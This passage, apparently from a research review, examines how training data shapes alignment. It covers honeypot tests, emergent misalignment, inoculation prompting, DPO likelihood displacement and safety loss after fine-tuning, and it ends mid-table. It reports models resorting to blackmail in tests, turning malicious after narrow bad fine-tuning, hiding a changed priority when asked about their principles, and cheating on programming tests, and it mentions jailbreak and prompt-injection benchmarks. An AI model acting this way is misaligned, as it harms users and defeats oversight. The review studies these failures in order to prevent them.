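| Test-like dilemmas with correct conduct | about 10,000 transcripts, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas with ethical reasons as well | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
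| Advice, without the step that improves the prompts | – | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | – | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the test-like transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RLHF. This worked even less well than selecting them for correct conduct. They suspect the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at evaluating such situations.

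To get responses that included reasons, researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it was writing and deleted them before training. The most effective instructions were for Claude to be open about its uncertainty, object openly to unjust rules, and leave the final decision to humans.

Two of the published transcripts show how subtle the difference is. In one, written without the instructions, an AI that assesses damaged ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system that staff consider unsafe. It declines, but spends most of its answer on how the rival threatens its goals. In the other, the AI has a chance to falsify performance data to correct an unfair comparison. It reasons through why this would be dishonest, then plans to record the problem and object through proper channels. A psychiatrist who only rated responses as good or bad would rate both as good. The results were similar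 when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 transcripts.

In one transcript from the advice set, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asks how far automated defences should go without human approval, because attacks now move faster than his analysts can. The assistant declines to name a threshold, since the answer depends on facts about the grid and other people should be involved in the decision. It suggests letting the system take easily reversed measures at once and requiring approval for anything that could cut off power. Training on conversations like this one improved behaviour on the honeypots, even though the assistant in the transcript has no tools and faces no threat of shutdown.

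Claude produced the advice set in stages. It took a section of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and invented a scenario to test it. It then wrote and improved the user's message, drafted a response under instructions to follow the constitution, and rewrote that response with the relevant section in view. Without the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the untreated model's 22%, so almost all of the benefit depended on revising drafts that a hurried reviewer might have accepted.

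The final rewrite also complicates the comparison between advice and test-like dilemmas. The advice responses received it, but the test-like ones apparently did not, so the advice set's efficiency may come from better responses as well as from its subject. The best comparison would rewrite the test-like responses in the same way.

Expert edits to a case set might have a similar effect, but in this experiment a model did the editing, under a single constitution from the company that trained it. Outside experts have knowledge that the constitution lacks, but they may not all apply the same standards, and the experiment doesn't show how well a lesson transfers when they don't.

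An average over three honeypots is weak evidence about a fourth, so the broader audit matters more. Kutasov and colleagues ran their models through an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the honeypot score but did not reduce misconduct in the audit, so the company would have lost a useful warning sign while most of the problem remained.

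Anthropic's released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from the honeypots, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

Lessons also transferred from training material that contained no user. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, then gave them a small amount of general chat training. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in a way that let the reader follow the character's reasons.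 This approach used far more text than the advice set, with some collections exceeding 300 million tokens.

An easier change also helped lessons transfer to a new setting. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises from reinforcement learning and added descriptions of tools, along with longer and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, and the user's message stayed the same. Behaviour on the honeypots improved noticeably faster with these versions mixed in than with plain chats alone. A team could do the same with the medication case by giving the assistant access to a pharmacy account it has no reason to use.

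To test whether the effects last, the researchers put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three had first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those had then trained on carefully written chat data. The advantage of the constitutional training persisted, and alignment continued to improve. But the test was fairly gentle, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training also encouraged. A long run that rewards only working code or correct answers would be a harder test.

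Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models, they don't fully understand why the methods work, and other laboratories may get different results. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

### Remedies found by automated researchers

The clearest support for the second qualification, about lessons from a single source, comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to correct ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The agents worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, they repeatedly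 proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score.

The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so it dropped to zero if there was no improvement on even one of them, however large the gains on the others. The agents never saw the test questions.

Chen and colleagues then tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents hadn't known about, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The gains also held up on models up to 4.7 times the size, and mostly held up in conversations of one to five turns where another AI improvised new scenarios.

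This is good evidence for the second of the four distances and some evidence for the fourth. For prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page take over the model, the agents trained on text tasks and the held-out test used an agent with tools. The study offers no evidence on the third distance because its design required each held-out test to involve the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction count as two mechanisms, for example, so a remedy for the first didn't have to work on the second.

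When the agents optimised against just one benchmark, little or none of the improvement transferred to others. In the prompt-injection experiment, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one on the benchmark it had worked on. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%. Three larger teams each optimised against a different jailbreak benchmark, and the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't used was close to zero. Prompts in a benchmark tend to share a format and an origin, much like variants of one seed. Lessons from a case set drawn entirely from one forum, or written by one clinic, may also fail to transfer, even if the set is large.

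Raising the test score further also brought diminishing returns in transfer. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared methods from different parts of the ranking in improvised conversations, scored from 1 to 10 with lower scores safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The researchers say that four methods per failure are too few to show where the benefit ends, but a team that keeps adding weight to gain a few more points on its own test may not get any more transfer.

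Most of the 1,601 methods combined new examples with a change in how the model trained on them, and about a quarter also altered its internal activations directly. The rules banned text written by the agents or by any larger model. Training examples came mainly from templates, public data sets and the small model's own answers, so none of the methods used responses like the psychiatrist's. Chen and colleagues reran the search for sycophancy remedies under different restrictions to separate the effect of the data from that of the other changes.

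| What the agents could change | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any data, plus training to match a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

This result counts against correcting a model with examples alone, but the scoring exaggerates how poorly that approach did. The two data-only searches closed about 40% of the gap on the benchmark for honest feedback, but only 1% to 2% on another, which tests whether the model sides with people who describe their own conflicts. The total score is a geometric mean, which pulled it towards the weaker result. Each condition was run only once, on one 2-billion-parameter model, and the comparison includes no held-out test.

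A second experiment, limited to changes in training data, went much better. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives. After more than 50 attempts, the best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released model, with its full alignment training, scored 72%.

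The agent had used the same audit to choose among its attempts, so the 65% probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, the result supports LIMA's view in one respect. A capable model with some preparation may need only a few thousand examples to bring out behaviour it can already produce. A model with 2 billion parameters may have much less of that behaviour to bring out.

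The typical set size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. Larger sets did not generally do better. For seven of the ten failures, higher-scoring methods used no more data than lower-scoring ones. The methods also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show how adding examples would affect any one method.

How the examples relate to each other may matter more. The best method for deception used pairs of examples that differed only in whether the user's statement was true. The model had to confirm the true statements and correct the false ones, so it couldn't succeed by always contradicting the user. The method gave the corrections extra weight, with two passes through them, and closed 82% of the gap.

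The best idea from a human researcher also trained the model on its own honest answers, but without such exact pairs. Anthropic puts the human researchers' result on deception at 20%. The humans had only one attempt each, while the agents could revise theirs many times, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the pairing. The comparison still supports using written variants to teach a distinction. For example, the set could pair the case of the man who wants to stop his tablets with a nearly identical one in which the man's doctor has told him to stop.

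### What later training erases

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model after its safety training, which can weaken that training even when the new data is harmless. One defence is to mix some of the safety examples into the later training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested how many examples this takes and which work best. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. An automated judge scored the model's answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

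| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals, balanced across kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The number of examples mattered more than which ones were chosen. Careful selection made the most difference at around 100 to 150 examples and almost none at 1,000. A related method chose refusals that closely resembled known examples of each kind of harm, and 100 of these brought the score down 41% to 1.39. The abstract describes this as 0.05% additional data, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%. That share is still small, which suggests that a team could feasibly repeat a sample of its cases in every later round. Adding more examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which limits this remedy.

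The main experiment may not test forgetting. Pham and colleagues describe the model only as Llama 2 7B, and if this was the base version rather than the safety-trained chat version, the safety examples were teaching it caution for the first time. A smaller check on models that had already learned to follow instructions gave a similar result. For Llama 3 Instruct, going from 50 to 100 balanced refusals lowered the harm score from 1.14 to 0.70. That check had no condition without safety examples, so it can't show how much caution the model would otherwise have lost.

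Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, looked at the original safety data instead. They hypothesized that a lesson is more fragile when later training resembles the examples that taught it. They represented each example by the model's internal activations at its last token and measured similarity by the angle between these vectors. For each later task, they picked the safety examples most similar to it, the least similar ones and a random selection. They trained a separate model on each selection, then fine-tuned each model on the task.

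The table shows how often a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts after training on 5,000 safety examples.

| Stage | Most similar examples | Random | Least similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| After general instructions | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| After summaries of chats | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| After general instructions, with 3% safety examples | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |
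| After summaries of chats, with 3% safety examples | 4.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Later training on harmless data undid most of the safety training, whichever safety examples were used. Similarity made a difference of 3 to 5 points, compared with a loss of about 30 to 40 points. Mixing safety examples into the later training helped far more than similarity did, especially for the chat summaries, where it lowered the random group from 36.7% to 3.3%.

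Any single difference between the most and least similar examples could be due to chance. The scores move in steps of a third of a percentage point, which fits a test of 300 prompts, but reliably distinguishing 44.7% from 39.7% would take about 1,500 independent prompts per model. The overall pattern is more convincing. Hsiung and colleagues ran eight such comparisons without added safety examples, covering two harmless tasks, two model sizes and two amounts of safety data, and the least similar examples did better in all eight, by 3 to 10 points. When the later training was deliberately harmful, one comparison went the other way.

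If the effect is real, later training on the same subject as a case set is the most likely to weaken its lessons. A pharmacy that fine-tunes the model on thousands of routine questions about tablets could weaken the lesson of the medication case more than a software company that fine-tunes it on code. The team still needs cases like the situations it cares about, so repeating some of those cases during later training is more practical than choosing different ones.

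Both studies measured whether models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, refuse plainly harmful requests. The good reply to the man with the tablets isn't a simple refusal, and nobody has shown that models lose such fine judgement at the same rate as they lose the habit of refusing. To test this, a team would have to use the same held-out seeds after each round of training and keep every variant of those seeds out of the cases it repeats in training.

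## What happens when failure examples are trained on

A model can generalize from bad responses as well as good ones. A case set contains both, so a team that up-weights it has to decide how training will handle the failures. The expert's verdict affects the model only if the training method uses it. The endorsing reply in the medication case could enter training in five ways.

| Use of the failure | What the model trains on | What should become more likely |
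|---|---|---|
| Imitation by mistake | The man's message and the endorsing reply, as a response to copy | The failure |
| Description in a document | An article about an assistant that told a man to stop his tablets | Whatever the article leads the model to expect of assistants |
| Label | The endorsing reply behind a marker for bad responses | The failure, but only after the marker |
| Preference pair | Both replies, with the psychiatrist's choice marked | The good reply, relative to the bad one |
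| Correction | The endorsing reply, then a message that takes it back | Noticing and repairing the mistake |

Teams train models to imitate failure examples only by accident. An export might drop the column that holds the verdicts, or a team might mistake a psychiatrist's rating of 1 out of 5 for the top grade.

### When the model copies the failure

Supervised fine-tuning makes a failing reply more likely in the same way as a good one. If the verdict that a reply failed is lost, training on that reply would therefore teach the model to endorse bad medical decisions, and the damage can spread well beyond medicine. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*.

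*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. What a model learns from a bad response therefore depends partly on the context around it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

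Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong ones, which were often exaggerated, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because the grader treated absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on the obvious sets produced more of them. Still, the endorsing reply in the medication case is much closer to the subtle kind, because it is wrong but fluent and warm.

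OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned in several subjects when it was trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A grading guide with reversed verdicts could therefore do the same kind of damage as a case set that is missing them.

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code it took three quarters. At weight 50, the 500 cases in the earlier mixture make up about a third of training, so if every case carried a failing reply, the bad share would exceed the quarter that was enough for health advice. If only a tenth of the cases lost their verdicts, the bad share would be about 3.4%.

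A small share of bad data isn't necessarily harmless. With 5% bad data, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature associated with misaligned models had become more active. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that even smaller shares can matter when the other examples don't settle what the model should do. They trained a model on documents about dispatchers who choose ships according to a set of rules called the Charter, even when a cheaper choice is available. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which following the Charter and maximising profit gave the same answer.

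On new decisions where the Charter conflicted with profit, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, this fell to 13%. The reverse change lowered profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in a model whose documents had described profit-seeking dispatchers. In ordinary chat, the model that now mostly chose profit still endorsed the Charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

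Much ordinary training data doesn't show whether a model should please users or serve their interests, because the same reply does both, as when it clearly answers a question about a recipe. If a few endorsing replies are the only examples where these goals conflict, they could have far more influence than their number suggests. By the same reasoning, a small set of hard cases with correct verdicts may teach the model which goal should come first, even when thousands of easy cases don't.

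Researchers still disagree about why narrow failures spread so widely. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. One of about 2.1 million features responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers brings out such a character because it would plausibly give those answers, and that the same character then answers questions about other topics, such as money and politics.

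This account fits the experiments well, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause is still contested. It also points out that most studies report a single rate based on a small set of open-ended questions. That rate can show that a model sometimes becomes malicious, but it might miss a model that has only become too eager to agree with its users.

### How good examples reverse the damage

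Fine-tuning on good examples can quickly undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned after the same number of updates.

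However, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another subject did more to stop the failure from spreading than to remove it. Some broader misbehaviour also remained above its original level after 180 updates. A team that had accidentally trained a model to endorse stopping medication would therefore need good medication cases, even if good legal advice made the model seem normal again.

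*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad, then good, then bad financial advice, using pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same 6,000 questions. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the unsafe ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

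Rao and colleagues also conclude that the rapid realignment largely disappears once lengths match. Their evidence for this is less clear than their evidence for the loss of resistance to further bad training, and all of it comes from one model tested mainly on eight questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) mentions work by Soligo and colleagues that found several ways to realign such models quickly, so rapid realignment is easier to believe than durable realignment.

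The confusion over length applies to case sets, since the psychiatrist's good reply is longer than the endorsement. Shortening the good replies or padding the failing ones to the same length would make the intended difference easier to learn and any improvement easier to interpret.

### Documents about good and bad conduct

Training data can also describe a failure without presenting it as a reply for the model to imitate. For example, an article about an assistant that persuaded a man to stop taking his tablets could still teach the model that AI systems behave this way.

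Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with equal amounts of good and bad documents. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with synthetic documents about AI behaviour making up roughly 1% of the text. The good documents, such as news stories, lecture transcripts and film plots, described an AI choosing the safe action in a high-stakes situation, while the bad ones described it choosing the harmful action.

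The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar scenarios. They did not use the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to generate documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives this rate for the 2,671 questions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with an instruction telling the model it was helpful, honest and harmless.

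| Documents about AI | Matching documents | Withheld questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text only | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Good documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Good documents in the final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Bad documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Bad documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
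| Bad documents in the final 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |

Good documents throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while the same share of bad documents raised it only to 51%. Only the improvement carried over to the withheld questions. These questions had the same two-option format, so they test similar new cases rather than a new setting.

The timing of the synthetic documents affected the base models more than the quantity did. Models trained on the documents only in the final stage received 500 million tokens of them, about a tenth of the amount given to models trained on them throughout. The documents made up half of the text in that stage, and their effect before post-training was larger in both directions. This is a reason to be especially careful with failures placed last when training on a case set.

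Surprisingly, the model trained on bad documents throughout chose the misaligned action less often after post-training (21% of the time) than the baseline model trained on ordinary web text (34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But the models trained on bad documents only late in training did worse than the baseline, so the advantage may depend on early exposure. The model trained on bad documents throughout had also begun to improve during midtraining, before that exposure ended, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs may account for part of the result. These findings don't justify adding failures to a case set late in development.

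Training on good documents somewhat reduced general ability. Across seven benchmarks, the average score after post-training fell from 49% to 45% for the model trained on them throughout, and to 47% for those trained on them later. Some scores fell further, from 85% to 74% on a test of easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. With only one run per version, some of the decline could be ordinary variation.

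### What multiple-choice questions can show

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The baseline's 45% is close to this, so the rise to 51% could mean only that the model lost a slight preference for good conduct. The rates of 68% to 74% after late training on bad documents do show a preference for the misaligned option. Tice and colleagues varied the wording and swapped the order of the options, because small models often favour the first option.

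Even a reliable preference is weak evidence of what a model would write. A multiple-choice version of the medication case might offer "confirm that he should stop" and "suggest that he call his doctor". Choosing the second is much easier than thinking of it unprompted and saying it kindly to someone who wants a different answer. The options also leave out the evasive reply, which promises nightly company and gives no warning. The test can therefore show whether training changed which of two stated actions a model favours, but a case set also has to change the replies the model writes.

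In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this difference with the same documents. Researchers trained one model, similar in size to o4-mini, on about 340 million tokens of the good documents and another on the same number of tokens of the bad ones. A third model was trained on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. On most of the seven chat tests, the models that had read about aligned and misaligned AIs scored similarly, and at least as high as the model that had read about neither. The model that had read about misaligned AIs behaved better than the one that had read about aligned AIs on a test of concern for people's well-being, but worse in a blackmail scenario. When the models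 acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make alignment more prominent in the model, which would help later training teach it good behaviour. If so, part of the benefit of describing a failure comes from the subject rather than the moral. The model in OpenAI's study was larger than the ones Tice and colleagues used and was trained differently afterwards, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But the gains on multiple-choice questions are weak evidence that a description of the medication case would improve the reply the man receives.

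Baines and colleagues also found that documents about the Charter helped more when they showed models following a rule than when they only described compliance with it. A team using documents should therefore write out the correct reply alongside any account of what went wrong.

### Preference pairs and likelihood displacement

Putting both replies in a preference pair uses the verdict directly. For a prompt x, a preferred response y<sup>+</sup> and a rejected response y<sup>−</sup>, the DPO loss is

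$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before DPO. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the margin in the square brackets. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if its own probability doesn't rise.

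Suppose training changes the log-probabilities of the two replies to the man as follows:

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | −20 | −25 | about 148 times less likely |
| Endorsing reply | −22 | −40 | about 66 million times less likely |

The psychiatrist's good reply has lost 5 in log-probability, which makes it e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times less likely. The endorsing reply has lost 18, so the margin improves by 13. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24, which looks like success. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases like this, where the probability of the preferred responses falls while the preference loss keeps falling.

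The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability that both replies lose must go to other responses. It might go to other wordings of the same good advice, which would leave the man no worse off. It might also go to the evasive reply, which is not in the pair and so is not penalized. Likelihood displacement is therefore not always a problem, but neither the loss nor the margin shows which outcome occurred.

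The effect can be severe when the preferred and rejected responses have similar meanings. *Unintentional Unalignment* includes experiments that train a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. When the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, the answers that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. For example, training a model to prefer "no" to "never" could make "yes" more likely. Making one form of refusal less likely may make refusals less likely in general.

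This conflicts with the earlier advice to edit a faulty reply instead of writing a new one, because an edit leaves the two responses very similar. If the evasive reply and its repaired version begin with the same 40 words, the probability of those words appears in both halves of the formula and cancels out, so the loss doesn't directly keep the shared opening likely. After the opening, the contexts are nearly the same, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected ending can easily lower that of the preferred one too.

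In practice, the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are often similar. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of both fell sharply, on test data as well as during training, and linked this to how developers build preference data. In one widely used dataset, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 chooses between their answers. An expert-written reply and a real failure will usually differ more than two of these answers do.

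A team can counter the effect by adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

In the example, the DPO loss falls by about 0.45. If α is 0.1, the added term rises by 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, so the total loss rises by about 0.05, which discourages that change. Too large an α would bring back the disadvantages of copying one expert's exact words.

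The team could also give changes in the rejected response half their usual weight. The change in the table would then have a margin of −5 + 9 = 4, while a change that keeps the good reply at −20 and lowers the bad one from −22 to −32 would have a margin of 5. Under ordinary DPO, the margins are 13 and 10, so the loss is lower for the change that makes the good reply less likely. A simpler precaution is to leave out nearly identical pairs, or to use only their repaired versions for supervised fine-tuning.

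Up-weighting preference pairs makes these effects more important. The factor that scales a pair's update starts at 0.5 and is still 0.21 at a margin of 13 with β at 0.1, so repeating the pair keeps widening the margin. Ren and Sutherland, whose work Rao and colleagues cite, describe a "squeezing effect" in which long DPO training lowers the likelihood even of desired outputs. A team that up-weights pairs should therefore track the log-probability of the good replies separately from the margin. If it falls, someone should read new responses to held-out cases before deciding whether the model has found better wording or lost the behavior the pairs were meant to teach.

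### Labels the model can condition on

A label lets the model learn from a failure without treating it as normal behaviour. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with *conditional training*. They scored each sentence or line of the training text and placed a marker for good text before those that reached a threshold, and a marker for bad text before the rest. The training loss for a segment x with marker c is

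$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(x \mid c)$$

The researchers prompted the finished model with the good marker so that it would write good text. In the medication case, the model would train on the psychiatrist's reply after the good marker and the endorsing reply after the bad one. The developer would then always supply the good marker when the model was in use.

The threshold matters as much here as for any other label. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the same work, describes tests of how the threshold affects the balance between alignment and capability. With a low threshold, the evasive reply would receive the good marker, and the model would learn that this reply is as acceptable as the one with the warning.

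Korbak and colleagues saw some loss of general ability, which they attributed to the model having seen too little text without markers. When they added new markers during fine-tuning, both capability and alignment dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens while the model adjusted. A set of 500 cases with a thousand tokens each would provide only half a million tokens, or 5 million if each case appeared ten times. Labels in ordinary words may therefore work better for a small set, because the model already understands them.

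*Inoculation prompting*, which two groups described in October 2025, trains a model on examples of bad behaviour with prompts that explicitly ask for it. The developer removes the request when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The trained models did not show emergent misalignment when tested with no instruction or with one that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

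The training loss may explain this. If the instruction already makes the failing response likely, the loss on it is low, so the model has little left to learn from it, and much of what it does learn applies only when the instruction is present. Training on insecure code presented as teaching material may have been harmless for a similar reason. Consistent with this, a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), found that instructions tended to give better protection after training if they had produced more of the bad behaviour before it.

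Finding a suitable instruction can be difficult. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out harmful advice, possibly because the untrained models refused. The best of ten rewordings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." That instruction would fit the endorsing reply poorly, because the assistant there is flattering and sincere. "Agree with whatever the user has decided" would describe the failure better.

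The protection also has a serious weakness, because the behaviour remains in the model. Tan and colleagues easily brought misalignment back with the instruction "You are evil". Even "You write secure code" brought some of it back, apparently because it resembled the training context. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that other work has found that statements with the same form as the training instruction can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite.

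This is a particular risk in the medication case. If the training prompt tells the assistant to agree with whatever the user has decided, a later user can produce nearly the same prompt by writing, "Just tell me I'm right." The man with the tablets already comes close to doing this. Inoculation could therefore fail for the people the case represents, so a team would have to test it on messages that press for agreement as well as on neutral ones.

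In two of their settings, Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation prevented less of the bad behaviour after more training steps. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. Their trained model also cheated more on programming tests when someone explicitly asked it to. Both findings count against giving inoculated failures a high weight or many repeats.

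Several groups have tried to limit these side effects. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples, which reduces the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back. In its harmful-advice experiments, among prompts that didn't ask for the behaviour, those structured like the training instruction still triggered it the most. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a small frozen addition to the model, which users cannot reproduce in a prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the instruction with a learned marker, but the bad behaviour can still appear without the marker.

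According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe inoculation as part of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper's survey of earlier work also describes inoculation as only partly protective when models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. Inoculation is most useful when a developer can't separate good behaviour from bad in the same data. In an expert-labelled set, experts have already separated the two, so a team that only wants to avoid teaching the endorsement can leave it out of supervised fine-tuning.

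### Failures followed by a correction

Sometimes the team has a reason to keep a failed response in the conversation, because a set that contains only good conversations gives the model no practice at correcting its own mistakes. If the assistant told the man last night that stopping his medication was the right decision, tonight's best response has to take that back. It could read: "I was wrong to agree with you yesterday. Stopping suddenly can bring the illness back, so please call your doctor or a pharmacist before you skip a dose."

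The training loss should cover the assistant's correction but not its earlier endorsement, which should serve only as context, as the user's words often do. If the endorsement is 60 tokens long and the correction is 40, a loss that covers both uses 60% of the response tokens to train the model to make the mistake before correcting it. The distinction is easy to miss because much training code treats every assistant message in a conversation as a response to copy.

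A response can also consider the failure without acting on it. In reasoning that the man doesn't see, the model might note that agreeing would please him, then reject the idea because it has never examined him. The closest evidence for this approach comes from the good documents of Tice and colleagues, many of which describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Models trained on them did much better than a model trained with most text about AI removed. But that model also lacked the examples of good conduct, so we can't tell from this comparison whether including the rejected option helped. Training one model on the same documents and another on versions without the passages in which the AI considers the harmful action would test this.

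## How heavy weighting can distort other behaviour

Weighting a case set heavily can improve the behaviour it targets but make other behaviour worse. This risk affects the third premise, about learning the intended lesson, and the fifth, about damage to other behaviour. Most experiments on these two premises use safety data, where the right response to a harmful request is to refuse. Fewer use replies like the psychiatrist's, which declines one thing and helps with another.

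### Telling the distortions apart

The table shows four distortions that could appear in a model that handles the original medication case perfectly.

| Distortion | What goes wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | The response depends on a detail that has nothing to do with the expert's reason | The man writes that he is "done with lithium", and the model endorses this because every training case said "tablets" | Reword the case and keep its meaning |
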